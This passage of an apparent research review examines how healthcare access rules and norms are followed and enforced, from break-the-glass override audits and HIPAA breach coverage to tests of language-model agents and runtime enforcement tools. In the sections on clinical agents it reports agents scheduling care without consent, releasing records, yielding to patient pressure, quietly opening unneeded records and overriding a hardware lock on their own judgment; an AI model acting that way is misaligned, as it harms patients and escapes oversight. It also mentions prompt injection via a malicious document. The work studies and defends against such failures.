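Norwegian hospitals also relied heavily on overrides. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

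Overrides are much rarer in My Health Record, Australia's national system, where patients can set a code that restricts who sees their record. The national audit office (ANAO) reported in 2019 that monthly overrides had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, still about 0.1% of all accesses. Only 8.2% of the overrides involved records on which the patient had set any restrictions. In the other cases there was nothing to override, which suggests that many users didn't understand the function.

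The Australian rate may also be low because few patients restrict access. In June 2019, only 0.1% of records had an access code. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *When patients have control over health data they restrict providers study shows* that 49% of 105 patients at a US clinic withheld some of their data when given the choice. If Australians restricted access as often, clinicians would need the override far more often.

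### Who checks the overrides?

None of these sources reports what share of overrides was reviewed, but Ferreira and colleagues note that audit functions are rarely used unless a serious breach needs investigation.

Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014). All four had written procedures for routine log checks, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative, and the few checks they made were mostly at patients' request. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it was almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered staff snooping in records.

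The Norwegian logs would also have been hard to use. Staff chose from predefined reasons that didn't fit their work well, or got past the requirement to give a reason by typing any word or character. In two of the trusts, employees had borrowed each other's logins, so access could be logged under the wrong person's name. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee gave a reason for opening a record, other staff could open it for the next 24 hours without giving one.

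In Australia, the agency that runs My Health Record asked the organisation responsible to explain each override. The Australian National Audit Office found that some organisations never replied and that some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the agency had not referred any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator, the OAIC, later surveyed general practices and pharmacies that had used the override in 2022, a year with 6,557 overrides across the whole system. Its report, *Handling of personal information* (2024), gives these results from up to 272 respondents:

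- 65% said their organisation had not used the override that year, although the agency's logs showed that it had.
- 28% made a record of each use.
- Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs, and more than half of those that reviewed their records had no schedule for doing so.
- Over 63% gave no reason that matched the legal test, which requires a serious threat to someone's health or safety or to the public.

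The last figure includes many respondents who believed they had never used the function, so it doesn't mean that 63% misused it. Just 5% gave only unauthorised reasons. Another 65 respondents said they had used the function with the patient's consent, which may be lawful but isn't what it is for. The survey left out public hospitals, so it provides little evidence about emergency departments.

### What frequent overrides imply

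If clinicians override a rule every day, the rule probably doesn't fit their work. The reasons users recorded in Porto show where one such rule failed. In 40% of overrides the user chose "urgency", which explains little. In 27% the user claimed that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. In the rest the user wrote their own reason, and just over half of these reasons (525) were that the user was the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One user overrode the restriction 126 times and gave this reason 124 times.

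A doctor who orders a test plainly needs the result, and one more authorization would cover the case:

```
a(physician, hospital, ordered_test, read_report)
```

This would remove at least 17% of the overrides, and probably more, since some of those who chose "urgency" may also have ordered the test. The software could check the condition against the hospital's own orders without relying on what the doctor types. But the restriction comes from national law, so the hospital may not be free to add the authorization. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the hospital should review its policy and that the law may not match how care works in practice.

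Frequent overrides also weaken the audit, because an employee who looks up a neighbour's record leaves the same kind of entry as thousands of colleagues doing their jobs. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse. They thought the informative entries would be better used to find out what access staff needed and write rules that allowed it without an override. Each such rule would also leave fewer entries for an auditor to read.

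The number of overrides doesn't always prevent review, though. Porto had about 70 overrides a month, few enough for one person to review. In the Australian survey, many organisations didn't know they had anything to review.

A low override rate doesn't prove that the rules work either. In My Health Record, overrides were rare but most were unnecessary, and a rate can also be low because clinicians give up and treat the patient without the record. To find out whether its rules block care, a hospital would need to ask the clinicians who stopped at the warning, as well as audit those who continued.

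### HIPAA and 1,577 breaches

An audit can only compare what people did with the existing rules, which may not cover what goes wrong. In *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?* (2017), Kafalı, Jones and colleagues compared HIPAA, the US health privacy law, with 1,577 breaches listed by the US Department of Health and Human Services. They wrote clauses of the law as norms and represented each breach by the norm it violated.

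One breach came to light in 2010, when a failure to erase the hard drives of discarded photocopiers exposed patient records. HIPAA requires organisations to have procedures for disposing of electronic media that hold patient data. The study writes this as a commitment:

```
c(healthcare_worker, covered_entity, media_disposal, erase_media)
```

A "covered entity" is an organisation bound by HIPAA, such as a hospital. The staff who discarded the photocopiers without erasing them violated the commitment. But HIPAA requires the organisation to have procedures, while the translated norm requires the worker to erase the drive. This change in who owes the duty matters because the notation's main purpose is to record who is accountable.

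HIPAA's treatment of emergencies causes another difficulty. One norm prohibits a physician from sharing a patient's information with family unless the patient consents, and another authorizes the physician to share it during a national disaster. If a disaster leaves a patient unconscious, both norms apply. In the law the second clause waives the first, but the two formulas omit this waiver, so software would also need a rule that gives the second norm priority.

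To measure coverage, two students independently wrote norms for each sampled breach and for the most relevant HIPAA clause, then settled their differences. Software compared four parts of the two norms: who owes the duty, to whom, under what condition, and what action the duty requires or forbids. It scored each part by how close the concepts were in a hierarchy of 104 healthcare concepts (a hard drive, for instance, is a kind of electronic medium) and averaged the four scores. If the clause logically included the broken norm, the condition and the action counted as full matches.

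Two cases show how widely the scores could vary. In one, a contractor looked up patient records without authorization and disclosed their contents. The matching clause prohibited exactly this, so the score was 1. In the other, an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients without hiding their names from each other. The students wrote the broken norm as a commitment to use blind copy, but the closest clause they found was an authorization to disclose information to the individual concerned. The method gives norms of different types a score of 0.001, so this breach counted as almost entirely uncovered. The score partly depends on how the students wrote the norms, and another team might have written the broken norm as a prohibition on disclosure.

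The study counted all 1,577 breaches by type but calculated coverage for only 40 of them:

| Type of breach | Reported | Sampled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 642 | 15 | 87% |
| Improper disposal | 58 | 3 | 83% |
| Hacking | 191 | 7 | 78% |
| Loss | 129 | 5 | 40% |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 338 | 10 | 32% |
| Unclassified | 219 | 0 | – |
| All | 1,577 | 40 | 65% |

The 65% is an average similarity score, so it doesn't mean that HIPAA had a clause for 65% of the breaches. The figures for individual types of breach are also uncertain, especially the one for improper disposal, which is based on three incidents.

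Kafalı and colleagues class theft and hacking as malicious and the other three types of breach as accidental. Of the 1,530 breaches they could classify, they counted 861 as malicious and 669 as accidental. Weighted by the number of incidents sampled, coverage averages about 84% for the malicious types and 43% for the accidental ones. The word "accidental" is misleading for unauthorized access, which can include staff who open records on purpose. Break-the-glass audits are meant to catch this misuse, and unauthorized access had the lowest coverage of any type.

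"Covered" means that a clause addressed something similar to what went wrong. Every incident in the sample happened anyway, and coverage doesn't show that the clause could have prevented it. In the photocopier case, for example, HIPAA dealt with the disposal of electronic media, but the drives still went out unerased. A hospital with high coverage probably needs better compliance more than new clauses. When coverage is low, the wording may need work, though the cause may also be a mismatch in how the norms were written. Kafalı and colleagues caution that more coverage doesn't necessarily mean better prevention, and their poster about the study lists validation of the metric as future work.

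The data also cover only privacy breaches. They would not include a patient harmed because a physician couldn't open a record, so the study can't show whether HIPAA's rules block emergency care.

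## Will an agent follow rules through its own reasoning?

A hand-programmed agent follows the norms its designers build into its decision cycle, if they foresaw the situation. Agents built on language models are harder to predict. Some almost always follow explicit rules in particular tests, while others give in to an insistent patient nearly half the time.

### Norms inside the decision cycle

The classical design is the belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the options it could pursue, and its intention is the option it has committed itself to. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described such an agent as a loop, and Vázquez-Salceda adds norms to it:

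1. The agent perceives its surroundings and revises its beliefs.
2. An `options` function generates what it could do, given its beliefs, its current intention and any new obligations.
3. A `filter` function chooses one option as the intention and rejects those that a norm forbids.
4. The agent finds a plan for the intention and carries out one action.
5. It perceives again and checks whether the plan still makes sense. From time to time, a `reconsider` function sends it back to step 2.

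Prohibitions only rule actions out, so an agent can handle them by filtering its options. Obligations have to add options, because an agent with only a filter could comply by doing nothing. Vázquez-Salceda borrows a solution from Frank Dignum and colleagues, in which a conditional obligation produces an event when its condition becomes true. If A owes B the action φ under the condition ψ, written O<sub>AB</sub>(φ | ψ), then A receives the event O<sub>AB</sub>(φ) as soon as ψ holds. A compares this event with its other goals and decides which to handle.

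Suppose an allocator agent is looking for a kidney recipient at 2 pm when a message arrives that surgeons have removed a heart from another donor. The agent adds this to its beliefs. This meets the condition of the six-hour rule and creates an obligation to assign the heart by 8 pm. A kidney can wait longer than a heart, so the agent reconsiders its intention to find a kidney recipient.

The agent can now carry on with the kidney, assign the heart at once to the first patient on the list, or get the hospital's quality report and then assign the heart. A second norm forbids assigning an organ before the hospital has ensured its quality, and the report hasn't arrived, so the filter removes the second option. The agent commits to the third and asks the hospital for the report. If the report arrives an hour later and shows an infection, the rest of the plan no longer makes sense, and the agent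 looks for another plan.

This design is easy to inspect, but the programmer still has to make the difficult decisions. The pseudocode lets an obligation that is "more important" than the current intention interrupt the agent, but it doesn't specify how to measure importance. Reconsidering takes a lot of computation, so the function that triggers it usually fires at random. An agent might therefore work on the kidney for some time before it turns to the heart. The pseudocode also doesn't cover the case where every option is forbidden, although Vázquez-Salceda wants agents to be able to break a norm when necessary.

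Prohibitions are also stronger than obligations. Another goal can outweigh an obligation, but the filter removes every forbidden option, however valuable. This difference matters for the dispute over language models below.

### Learning norms from what clinicians do

A belief-desire-intention agent can use only the norms that somebody has translated into its language. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) tried to have agents learn other norms by observation, using data from 2016 to 2020 on ten neurologists at a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don, Russia. Their model separates descriptive norms (what clinicians usually do) from prescriptive norms (what they ought to do).

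For the descriptive part, Li and colleagues scored each neurologist on how varied their choice of diagnostic approaches was. They sorted the scores into five clusters and combined these into one distribution to represent the collective norm. Agents simulating doctors then tried to estimate this distribution. At each step, half of them sent out information about their own tendencies, and the other half used it to update their estimates. The researchers measured success by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In a simulation with 20 agents, it fell below 0.1 after 1,104 steps. The share of agents that reached a good estimate dropped from nearly 95% with 80 agents to about 75% with 110.

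Li and colleagues describe the collective norm as the current best clinical practice, but the score can't support that because it measures variety. A doctor who divides patients evenly between three useful tests gets the same score as one who divides them evenly between three useless tests.

The prescriptive part used two rules:

- N₁: doctors must use three particular tests (Romberg, Hallpike and the step test).
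- N₂: chief and assistant doctors must attend a teaching activity every 31 time steps.

In each experiment, the simulated doctors had to pick out these rules from among six decoys, drawn from a set of 30. They began with a low belief in every candidate. When an agent saw colleagues act in ways that seemed to go against their own interests, it raised its belief in norms that would explain the behaviour. The update is a form of Bayes' rule, in which the new belief in a norm is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed action if the norm were in force. Earlier methods of this kind sometimes learned pointless norms, so every 100 steps the agents also tried out the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs based on the outcome.

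The method did what it was designed to do. In a group of ten, the agents learned N₁ within about 1,500 steps. In a group of 20, after 5,000 steps, their average belief was 0.87 in N₁ and 0.80 in N₂, higher than in any of the decoys.

However, the simulation rewarded the agents for obeying the rules they were supposed to discover. Each test subtracted 0.1 from an agent's reward, complying with N₁ added 1, and breaking it subtracted 3. An agent that used all three tests ended up with 0.7, and one that used none with −3. The experiment shows that agents can work out from behaviour a rule that their environment already enforces, but not that the rule is a real duty. Li and colleagues chose the three tests because they were the clinic's most common combination, so they had treated a habit as a duty before the agents learned anything.

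Common practice can be a poor guide to duty. Doctors may favour a test because the equipment is in the room, and ten colleagues who train each other may share a mistake. A duty that applies only in a rare emergency hardly appears in five years of records. Worst of all, an agent that learns from common practice will miss a duty that most people neglect. If it learned from the Norwegian access logs, for example, it would take self-authorization to be the normal way to open a record.

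Seeing colleagues punish an act gives an agent better evidence of a duty than seeing how they behave. Such evidence still wouldn't have helped much in Norway, because the hospital trusts hardly ever checked the logs and there would have been little punishment to observe.

### Unfamiliar norms and familiar ones

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn norms from punishment. They invented 48 arbitrary norms for a community of debating agents, such as including a star symbol or writing "drendal" in place of "and". A newcomer, running on the small model Gemma-3 4B, answered exam questions alongside two agents that knew the norm. These agents shared their reasoning if the newcomer's message complied and otherwise replied "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moved from watching to taking part.

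The newcomer could not learn the norm just from remembering the last ten debates, even with a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a module that rewrote the newcomer's message to fit the norm it had inferred. With Gemma 4 31B in the module, messages followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. The agents followed norms about inserting a symbol or phrase much more often (61%) than norms about using a word an exact number of times (17%). Some of those failures probably happened more because the agents had trouble counting than because they misunderstood the norm.

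Compliance could also differ widely between nearly identical rules. When a norm required messages to begin with a made-up word, one version of the module, running on Qwen3 8B, complied 62% of the time if the word was "gramblix" but only 2% of the time if it was "zorbax". A hospital that tested such an agent on one rule would therefore learn little about whether it would follow another.

The agents kept copying pointless behaviour even when it hurt their performance. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and had some community members do things like open with a sonnet. Even the best module, on Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its norm-following. Young children in similar experiments copy less when copying has a downside. Most of the models here were small, though, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest current ones.

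Models do far better with norms that everyone knows. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* used five of these, including knocking before entering a room and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm appeared in six stories, in which someone kept or broke it and bystanders praised, advised, scolded or ignored them. Five models answered eight questions about each story, first as text and then as a four-panel comic strip:

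| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (best) | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick (worst) | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

The hardest stories involved metanorms, where a bystander scolds other bystanders for letting a violation pass, and median accuracy on these was 75%. Six of the eight questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. The models tested are older, and newer ones would presumably score higher. But the test measures only whether a model can recognise a violation, not whether it will avoid committing one.

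### Clinical agents under pressure

Knowing the rule was not enough to make agents follow it in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on a patient's behalf in long tasks such as arranging care. The test includes a guide that tells the agent when it needs consent. Agents read the guide in 76% of runs but still often broke the rule. Some scheduled care without the patient's permission, and others released records before confirming which information the patient was willing to share and with whom. In seven hard scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of these runs passed the strict standard. Each scenario contained one permission that almost all agents missed.

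The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save steps. Among runs that achieved the required outcomes, those with a violation took 80 steps on average and those without took 56. Some of that gap comes from harder tasks and different models, but when the same model worked on the same scenario, runs with a violation were still six steps longer on average. The first violation typically came 42% of the way through a run, so the agents weren't just running out of time.

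The volume of rules is a problem in itself. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a handbook of 1,290 documents and 75 tasks from US health administration, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment or reviewing such a request. The best of 30 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of the tasks. No combination completed as many as 20% of the tasks in all three attempts. When agents had to do all the tasks in one session, the completion rate dropped to 3.8%. These scores count every kind of failure, including poor paperwork and mishandled phone calls, so they don't measure how often agents broke a rule. Stronger models have appeared since May 2026.

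Pressure from patients makes it easier to isolate rule-following. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients try to talk a model acting as the doctor into treatment that guidelines don't support. Each of 19 models went through 75 encounters, with results that included these:

| Model | Gave in to the patient |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 | 1.3% |
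| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.7% |

More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, resisted better than GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital would need to test the exact model it planned to use.

An agent can break a privacy rule unnoticed by opening a record it doesn't need and never mentioning it in its answer. HIPAA generally limits the use of patient data to the minimum necessary, so such access can be a breach even if nothing leaks. To detect it, *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) ran five models through 374,000 trials with synthetic patient records and examined what the agents opened as well as what they wrote. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a similar audit, found that a prompt asking for care with privacy left more than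 half of the risk in place. Marking data as confidential made leakage worse, and agents that completed more tasks also did worse on privacy.

Agents seem especially likely to break rules when a situation is urgent. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a medical agent that properly declined to prescribe an antibiotic for a feverish child without a physician's verification. In a second scenario, the agent was cut off from help while a patient's condition worsened, and it overrode a hardware lock, reasoning that saving a life outweighed the security rule. Many hospitals would want a doctor to do the same, which is why they have break-the-glass functions. The agent's override is problematic because it invented the exception itself, without a function that logs the override for review.

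*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that, in a simulated workplace outside medicine, urgency pushed every model's compliance towards zero when the agents had no explicit mandate. If clinical agents behave the same way, they would break the rules most often in emergencies.

Agents did much better in other tests. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) had users press agents to make a change that required verification first. In 960 conversations each, five models, including two versions of GPT-6, never made the change without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. The small model Ministral 3B gave in to the pressure in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed some authority. One of the GPT-6 models, Luna, had abandoned correct answers under pressure in an earlier part of the study, yet it never broke the verification rule.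 Abandoning a correct answer and taking a forbidden action therefore appear to be separate weaknesses, at least in the stronger models.

### Can norms govern a system built on optimisation?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better training can't remove the faults seen in these results. In Sarma's view, systems built on optimisation can follow rules, but norms can never govern them.

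Sarma uses "norm" in a narrower sense than the rest of the field. A rule, such as "do not output X", covers a case someone has listed. A norm, such as "do not assert something without sufficient evidence", also applies to situations nobody foresaw, so no finite list of rules can replace it. Most of the norms in a normative multi-agent system would count as rules for Sarma, including the six-hour limit for hearts, though the requirement to ensure an organ's quality is closer to a norm.

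Sarma argues that a norm can govern a system only if the system meets two conditions. The first is incommensurability, which means the system treats some boundaries as absolute and doesn't trade them against other values. The second is "apophatic responsiveness", the ability to stop when a boundary is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Something like an alarm, outside the system's ordinary reasoning, must trigger the stop. If the system relied on reasoning to detect that its own reasoning was faulty, it would need a monitor to check that reasoning, then another to check the monitor, and so on without end.

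Sarma argues that language models fail both conditions because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and training then pushes the first model towards high scores. This puts accuracy, politeness and safety on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. It also can't really stop, because a refusal is just the highest-scoring output. Sarma considers flattery, invented facts and reasoning that doesn't match the conclusion predictable results of this design. Safety filters don't make the system meet the conditions, since they manage it from outside.

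A system that scores everything on a single scale will trade away a boundary only if other benefits can outweigh the penalty for crossing it. Suppose everything apart from the boundary is worth between 0 and M points, and crossing the boundary subtracts K points, with K greater than M. Forbidden options then score at most M − K, which is below zero, while permitted options score at least zero. The system therefore never knowingly crosses the boundary, just as if it had the filter of a belief-desire-intention agent. Sarma rejects an infinite penalty as unstable, but a finite one is enough here.

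The objection still partly holds when the outcome is uncertain. With a penalty of K = 100, the system would accept a 5% risk of crossing the boundary in return for a gain of 10, because the expected penalty is only 5. Hospitals also accept a small risk of serious harm whenever a surgeon operates, so this alone doesn't distinguish machines from people. A more practical worry is that a trained model's penalties may be too small or may not apply in unfamiliar situations.

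A deeper problem with inferring behaviour from training is that Sarma's proof covers only systems whose every internal step "is exhaustively determined by maximizing an objective function". Training maximises a score, but a trained language model computes likely next words from fixed weights without using the score. Sarma makes the same distinction when replying to the objection that evolution also optimised human beings. According to that reply, evolution shaped mechanisms that now run by their own logic, so people can still have absolute boundaries. The same seems possible for a network shaped by training. The way a model was trained therefore doesn't rule out such boundaries, though this doesn't prove that any current model has them.

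Behavioural evidence can't settle the matter on Sarma's terms, because it can show that the alarm is absent but never that it is present. When a model gives in to a patient, this counts as a sign of its architecture, whereas a person who gives in has merely failed to use a capacity that Sarma takes people to have. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds firm in all 75 encounters, this counts as good mimicry or as a sign of too little pressure.

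A hospital might argue that it only needs agents to behave reliably, whether or not they follow rules through their own reasoning. It already trusts infusion pumps without asking what governs them, and Vázquez-Salceda's institutions judge agents only by their messages and actions. Sarma answers that a courtroom recording and a witness can produce the same sentence, but only the witness has obligations. Sarma adds that imitated rule-following breaks down in new situations, under hostile pressure and when goals conflict, which is where accountability matters most.

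That last claim is the most useful part of the argument, because people can test it without agreeing on what an agent is. The evidence so far is mixed. The missed permissions in *BABA-Bench* and the effect of urgency support the claim, but for the stronger models the verification test is evidence against it. Sarma also has good grounds for insisting that people remain accountable for what these systems do. A hospital can accept that without accepting the proof, and the team using CREDO already worked that way.

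Even if a model breaks a rule in none of 960 test conversations, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital with 10,000 such conversations a month could therefore have up to around 30 breaches a month. This estimate holds only if the hospital's conversations resemble those in the test.

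## How are rules enforced on agents that can break them?

A hospital can check an agent's design before putting it to work, block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, or detect a violation afterwards and respond. Vázquez-Salceda thinks the choice depends on control. Only someone with full control over an agent can prevent violations, and everyone else has to define violations and plan for them. Control is often partial. A hospital may have no influence over how a supplier's agent reasons but still control the database the agent writes to, which is enough to block many actions.

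### Checking the design before deployment

The home-care robot ALMI must call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, if the person agrees. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* explains how engineers can check a design against this rule. The engineers draw the robot's control logic in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning. A tool then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rule forbids. If it finds one, it prints it as a counterexample.

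In the paper's example, the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The tool produces this counterexample:

| Minutes after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects a person on the floor while it is fetching ingredients |
| 3 | It abandons the errand |
| 5 | It establishes that the person agrees to a call, and calls |

The call comes a minute late. The errand used three of the five minutes, so the engineers know which part of the design to change. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault because the robot usually responds to a fall immediately and is late only when it is busy.

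Once a design passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from the diagram. But the check covers only what the engineers put in the diagram. For example, the four minutes start when the robot detects the fall, so a robot that takes ten minutes to detect a fall in a dark hallway could still pass.

Agents built on language models are harder to check this way, because nobody can draw a model's billions of learned weights as a readable diagram. Engineers could instead diagram the software around the language model and assume that the model might choose any action. The design then passes only if the surrounding software stops every forbidden action.

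### Blocking a forbidden action

Some platforms for electronic institutions enforce norms only by blocking violations. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of ISLANDER, the language used to specify CARREL, and AMELI, the platform that runs ISLANDER specifications. Agents on AMELI can never violate a norm. Another language, 2OPL, lets the designer decide for each norm whether to block violations or punish them.

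AgenticRei, which *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* introduced in June 2026, blocks the actions of agents built on language models. Suppose a hospital's billing agent tries to read a patient's treatment plan:

1. **Extract.** Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the request and reduces it to three items: who is acting (the billing agent), the action (read) and the resource (the treatment plan). It also collects any credentials the agent presents and discards those from issuers the hospital's policy doesn't trust.
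2. **Evaluate.** A logic engine outside the language model compares the request with the rules. The hospital has banned the agent from reading protected health information, and a separate vocabulary classes treatment plans as health information. The ban therefore applies even though no rule mentions treatment plans.
3. **Apply.** The engine prohibits the action, so the software doesn't carry it out and sends the agent a message about the violation. If the engine had permitted the action, the software would have carried it out and added any resulting duties to the reply.

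The language model has no part in the decision, so if a malicious document leads the agent to request the treatment plan, the request still fails. Messages to other agents go through the same three steps. Each decision also leaves a record of the rule applied and the version of the policy in force.

In preliminary measurements on a single machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds to make a decision, including less than 1 millisecond for the query to the logic engine. That is fast enough for almost anything an agent does in a hospital. However, AgenticRei is still a prototype and does not yet connect to the platforms that companies use to run agents.

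The prototype also only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers but doesn't verify a digital signature, so a forged credential with a trusted issuer's name would pass. This is a serious gap because people use credentials to authorise exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, an approval from the compliance authority lifts a ban on exporting regulated data.

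Even a genuine approval can become invalid before it is acted on. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval no longer holds. Similarly, an organ could pass its quality check and then fail a late laboratory test. The paper's remedy is to check again just before the action and whenever the facts, the rules or someone's authority changes.

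Blocking forbidden actions can add steps to an agent's work or prevent it from reaching its goal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured these effects with a planning program that ignored the rules, so that enforcement was the only difference between runs. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. In 79 runs, there was no permitted way to reach the goal, so the software had to let the mission fail.

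Blocking can also help an agent succeed. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small, fixed checks on an agent's requests and on the state of the database raised its success rate on a benchmark by stopping errors that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible. The two results are compatible because a block helps an agent that can still find a permitted route but ends the task if there isn't one.

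### Steering a rehabilitation robot

An enforcement system can also give an agent instructions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, from April 2026, describes such a system, SLEEC@run.time, designed for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot guides their exercises, brings their meals and receives their heart rate and glucose trends from a smartwatch. A separate program monitors the situation, applies nine SLEEC rules and sends the robot commands that override its own plans.

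For example, if a patient stops exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages them to continue. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to proceed. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Four academic experts reviewed the rules in separate interviews, and the developers revised the rules between interviews. After one revision, the robot asks for permission to keep the door open when the room is too warm, because patients may want it closed for privacy. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC-based methods, so their approval is weak evidence that nurses or patients would accept the rules.

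The developers then ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the system selected the expected response every time. But they worked out the expected responses from the same rules, so the tests could not reveal a rule that was wrong to begin with. The mealtime rule seems to have such a fault:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The patient isn't ready to eat | Remind them |
| Unless they are asleep | Wake them gently, and alert a nurse if this takes over five minutes |
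| Unless they are in REM sleep | Let them sleep and inform a nurse |
| Unless they are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar | Alert a nurse |

SLEEC@run.time uses Troquard and colleagues' reading of stacked exceptions, in which a later exception applies only if all the earlier ones are true. The last line therefore applies only to patients in REM sleep. If a patient is awake and at the same risk, the robot reminds them to eat, but the rule doesn't require it to alert a nurse. The robot's ordinary monitoring can alert staff to abnormal readings, so it might catch this case, but a safety rule shouldn't depend on that.

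The system took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and 104 at most, to turn a change in conditions into an instruction. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds of that. To test how evaluation time scales, the developers generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so ten times as many clauses would take about a hundred times as long. This hardly matters for one robot with nine rules, but it might for a hospital that wanted to enforce its whole handbook.

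These tests used simulated sensor readings and a small Turtlebot in place of the humanoid. On the real humanoid, ARI, the developers demonstrated only the exercise rule. The ARI prototype doesn't implement time limits, so it can't enforce the one-minute rest in that rule. The measured times also leave out any delay while the robot reaches a state in which it can safely change tasks. For example, a robot carrying a hot meal may have to put it down first. A delay of this kind made ALMI's emergency call late.

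### Detecting and repairing a violation

If a hospital can't prevent a violation, it needs a plan for dealing with one. Vázquez-Salceda attaches such a plan to each norm. His worked example is the rule that the allocator must not assign an organ before the hospital has ensured its quality. The violation condition is:

```
NOT(done(ensure_quality(organ))) AND done(assign(organ, recipient))
```

The full record has five parts:

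| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | The allocator must not assign an organ if the hospital hasn't ensured its quality |
| Violation | The allocator has assigned the organ, and the hospital hasn't ensured its quality |
| Detection | When an assignment starts, check whether the hospital has ensured the organ's quality |
| Sanction | Inform the board of the transplant organisation |
| Repair | Stop the assignment, record the incident, wait for the quality check, confirm that it is done and resume |

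The detection step responds when an assignment starts, but the violation is complete only when the assignment is done. If the software is quick enough, the repair therefore works much like a block. This timing matters because no repair can help once a surgeon has transplanted an untested organ.

The repair has no time limit, which is a weakness. If the hospital takes two hours to test a heart, the allocator loses two of the six hours it has to assign it. If the hospital never finishes, the assignment stays on hold and the allocator breaks the six-hour rule because of the hospital's delay. The record should also specify whom to alert if the quality check doesn't arrive in time. `ensure_quality` has to mean that the organ passed the tests. If it meant only that the hospital had done them, the assignment would resume even for an organ that had failed.

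Different authorities can set the punishment for a violation and the duty to repair it. In the model from *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), a violation brings both, and they can come from different norms. For instance, the hospital's protocol could require staff to put the organ on hold, while national law sets the punishment. The hospital could then improve its repair without waiting for the law to change.

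### Police agents and alarms

Enforcing rules also requires detecting violations. Vázquez-Salceda first considers a central coordinator that controls every agent's goals, but rejects it because it wouldn't scale or adapt well. He then considers having all agents monitor each other, but each agent would have to know everyone else's rules, and several might check the same agent while another went unchecked.

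He settles on police agents, an idea he takes from John Fox and Subrata Das's "guardian agents". One or more programs can fill the police role, and they judge other agents by their actions, much as traffic police judge drivers.

A police agent would soon be overloaded if it watched everything, so the platform helps with monitoring. The police agent puts an action, such as assigning an organ, on a "black list". The platform then sends it an alarm whenever any agent starts, performs or completes that action, and the police agent checks whether the action was legal. This works only for actions that the institution has defined in advance.

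Violations of obligations have to be detected differently. In many theories an agent must fulfil an obligation the instant it arises, which no real agent can do. Vázquez-Salceda therefore gives each obligation a reaction time, and the agent commits a violation only when that time runs out. Checking every deadline each second would take a lot of computation in a large institution, so the platform sets a timer instead. When surgeons remove a heart, for example, the platform starts a timer that sends a signal six hours later.

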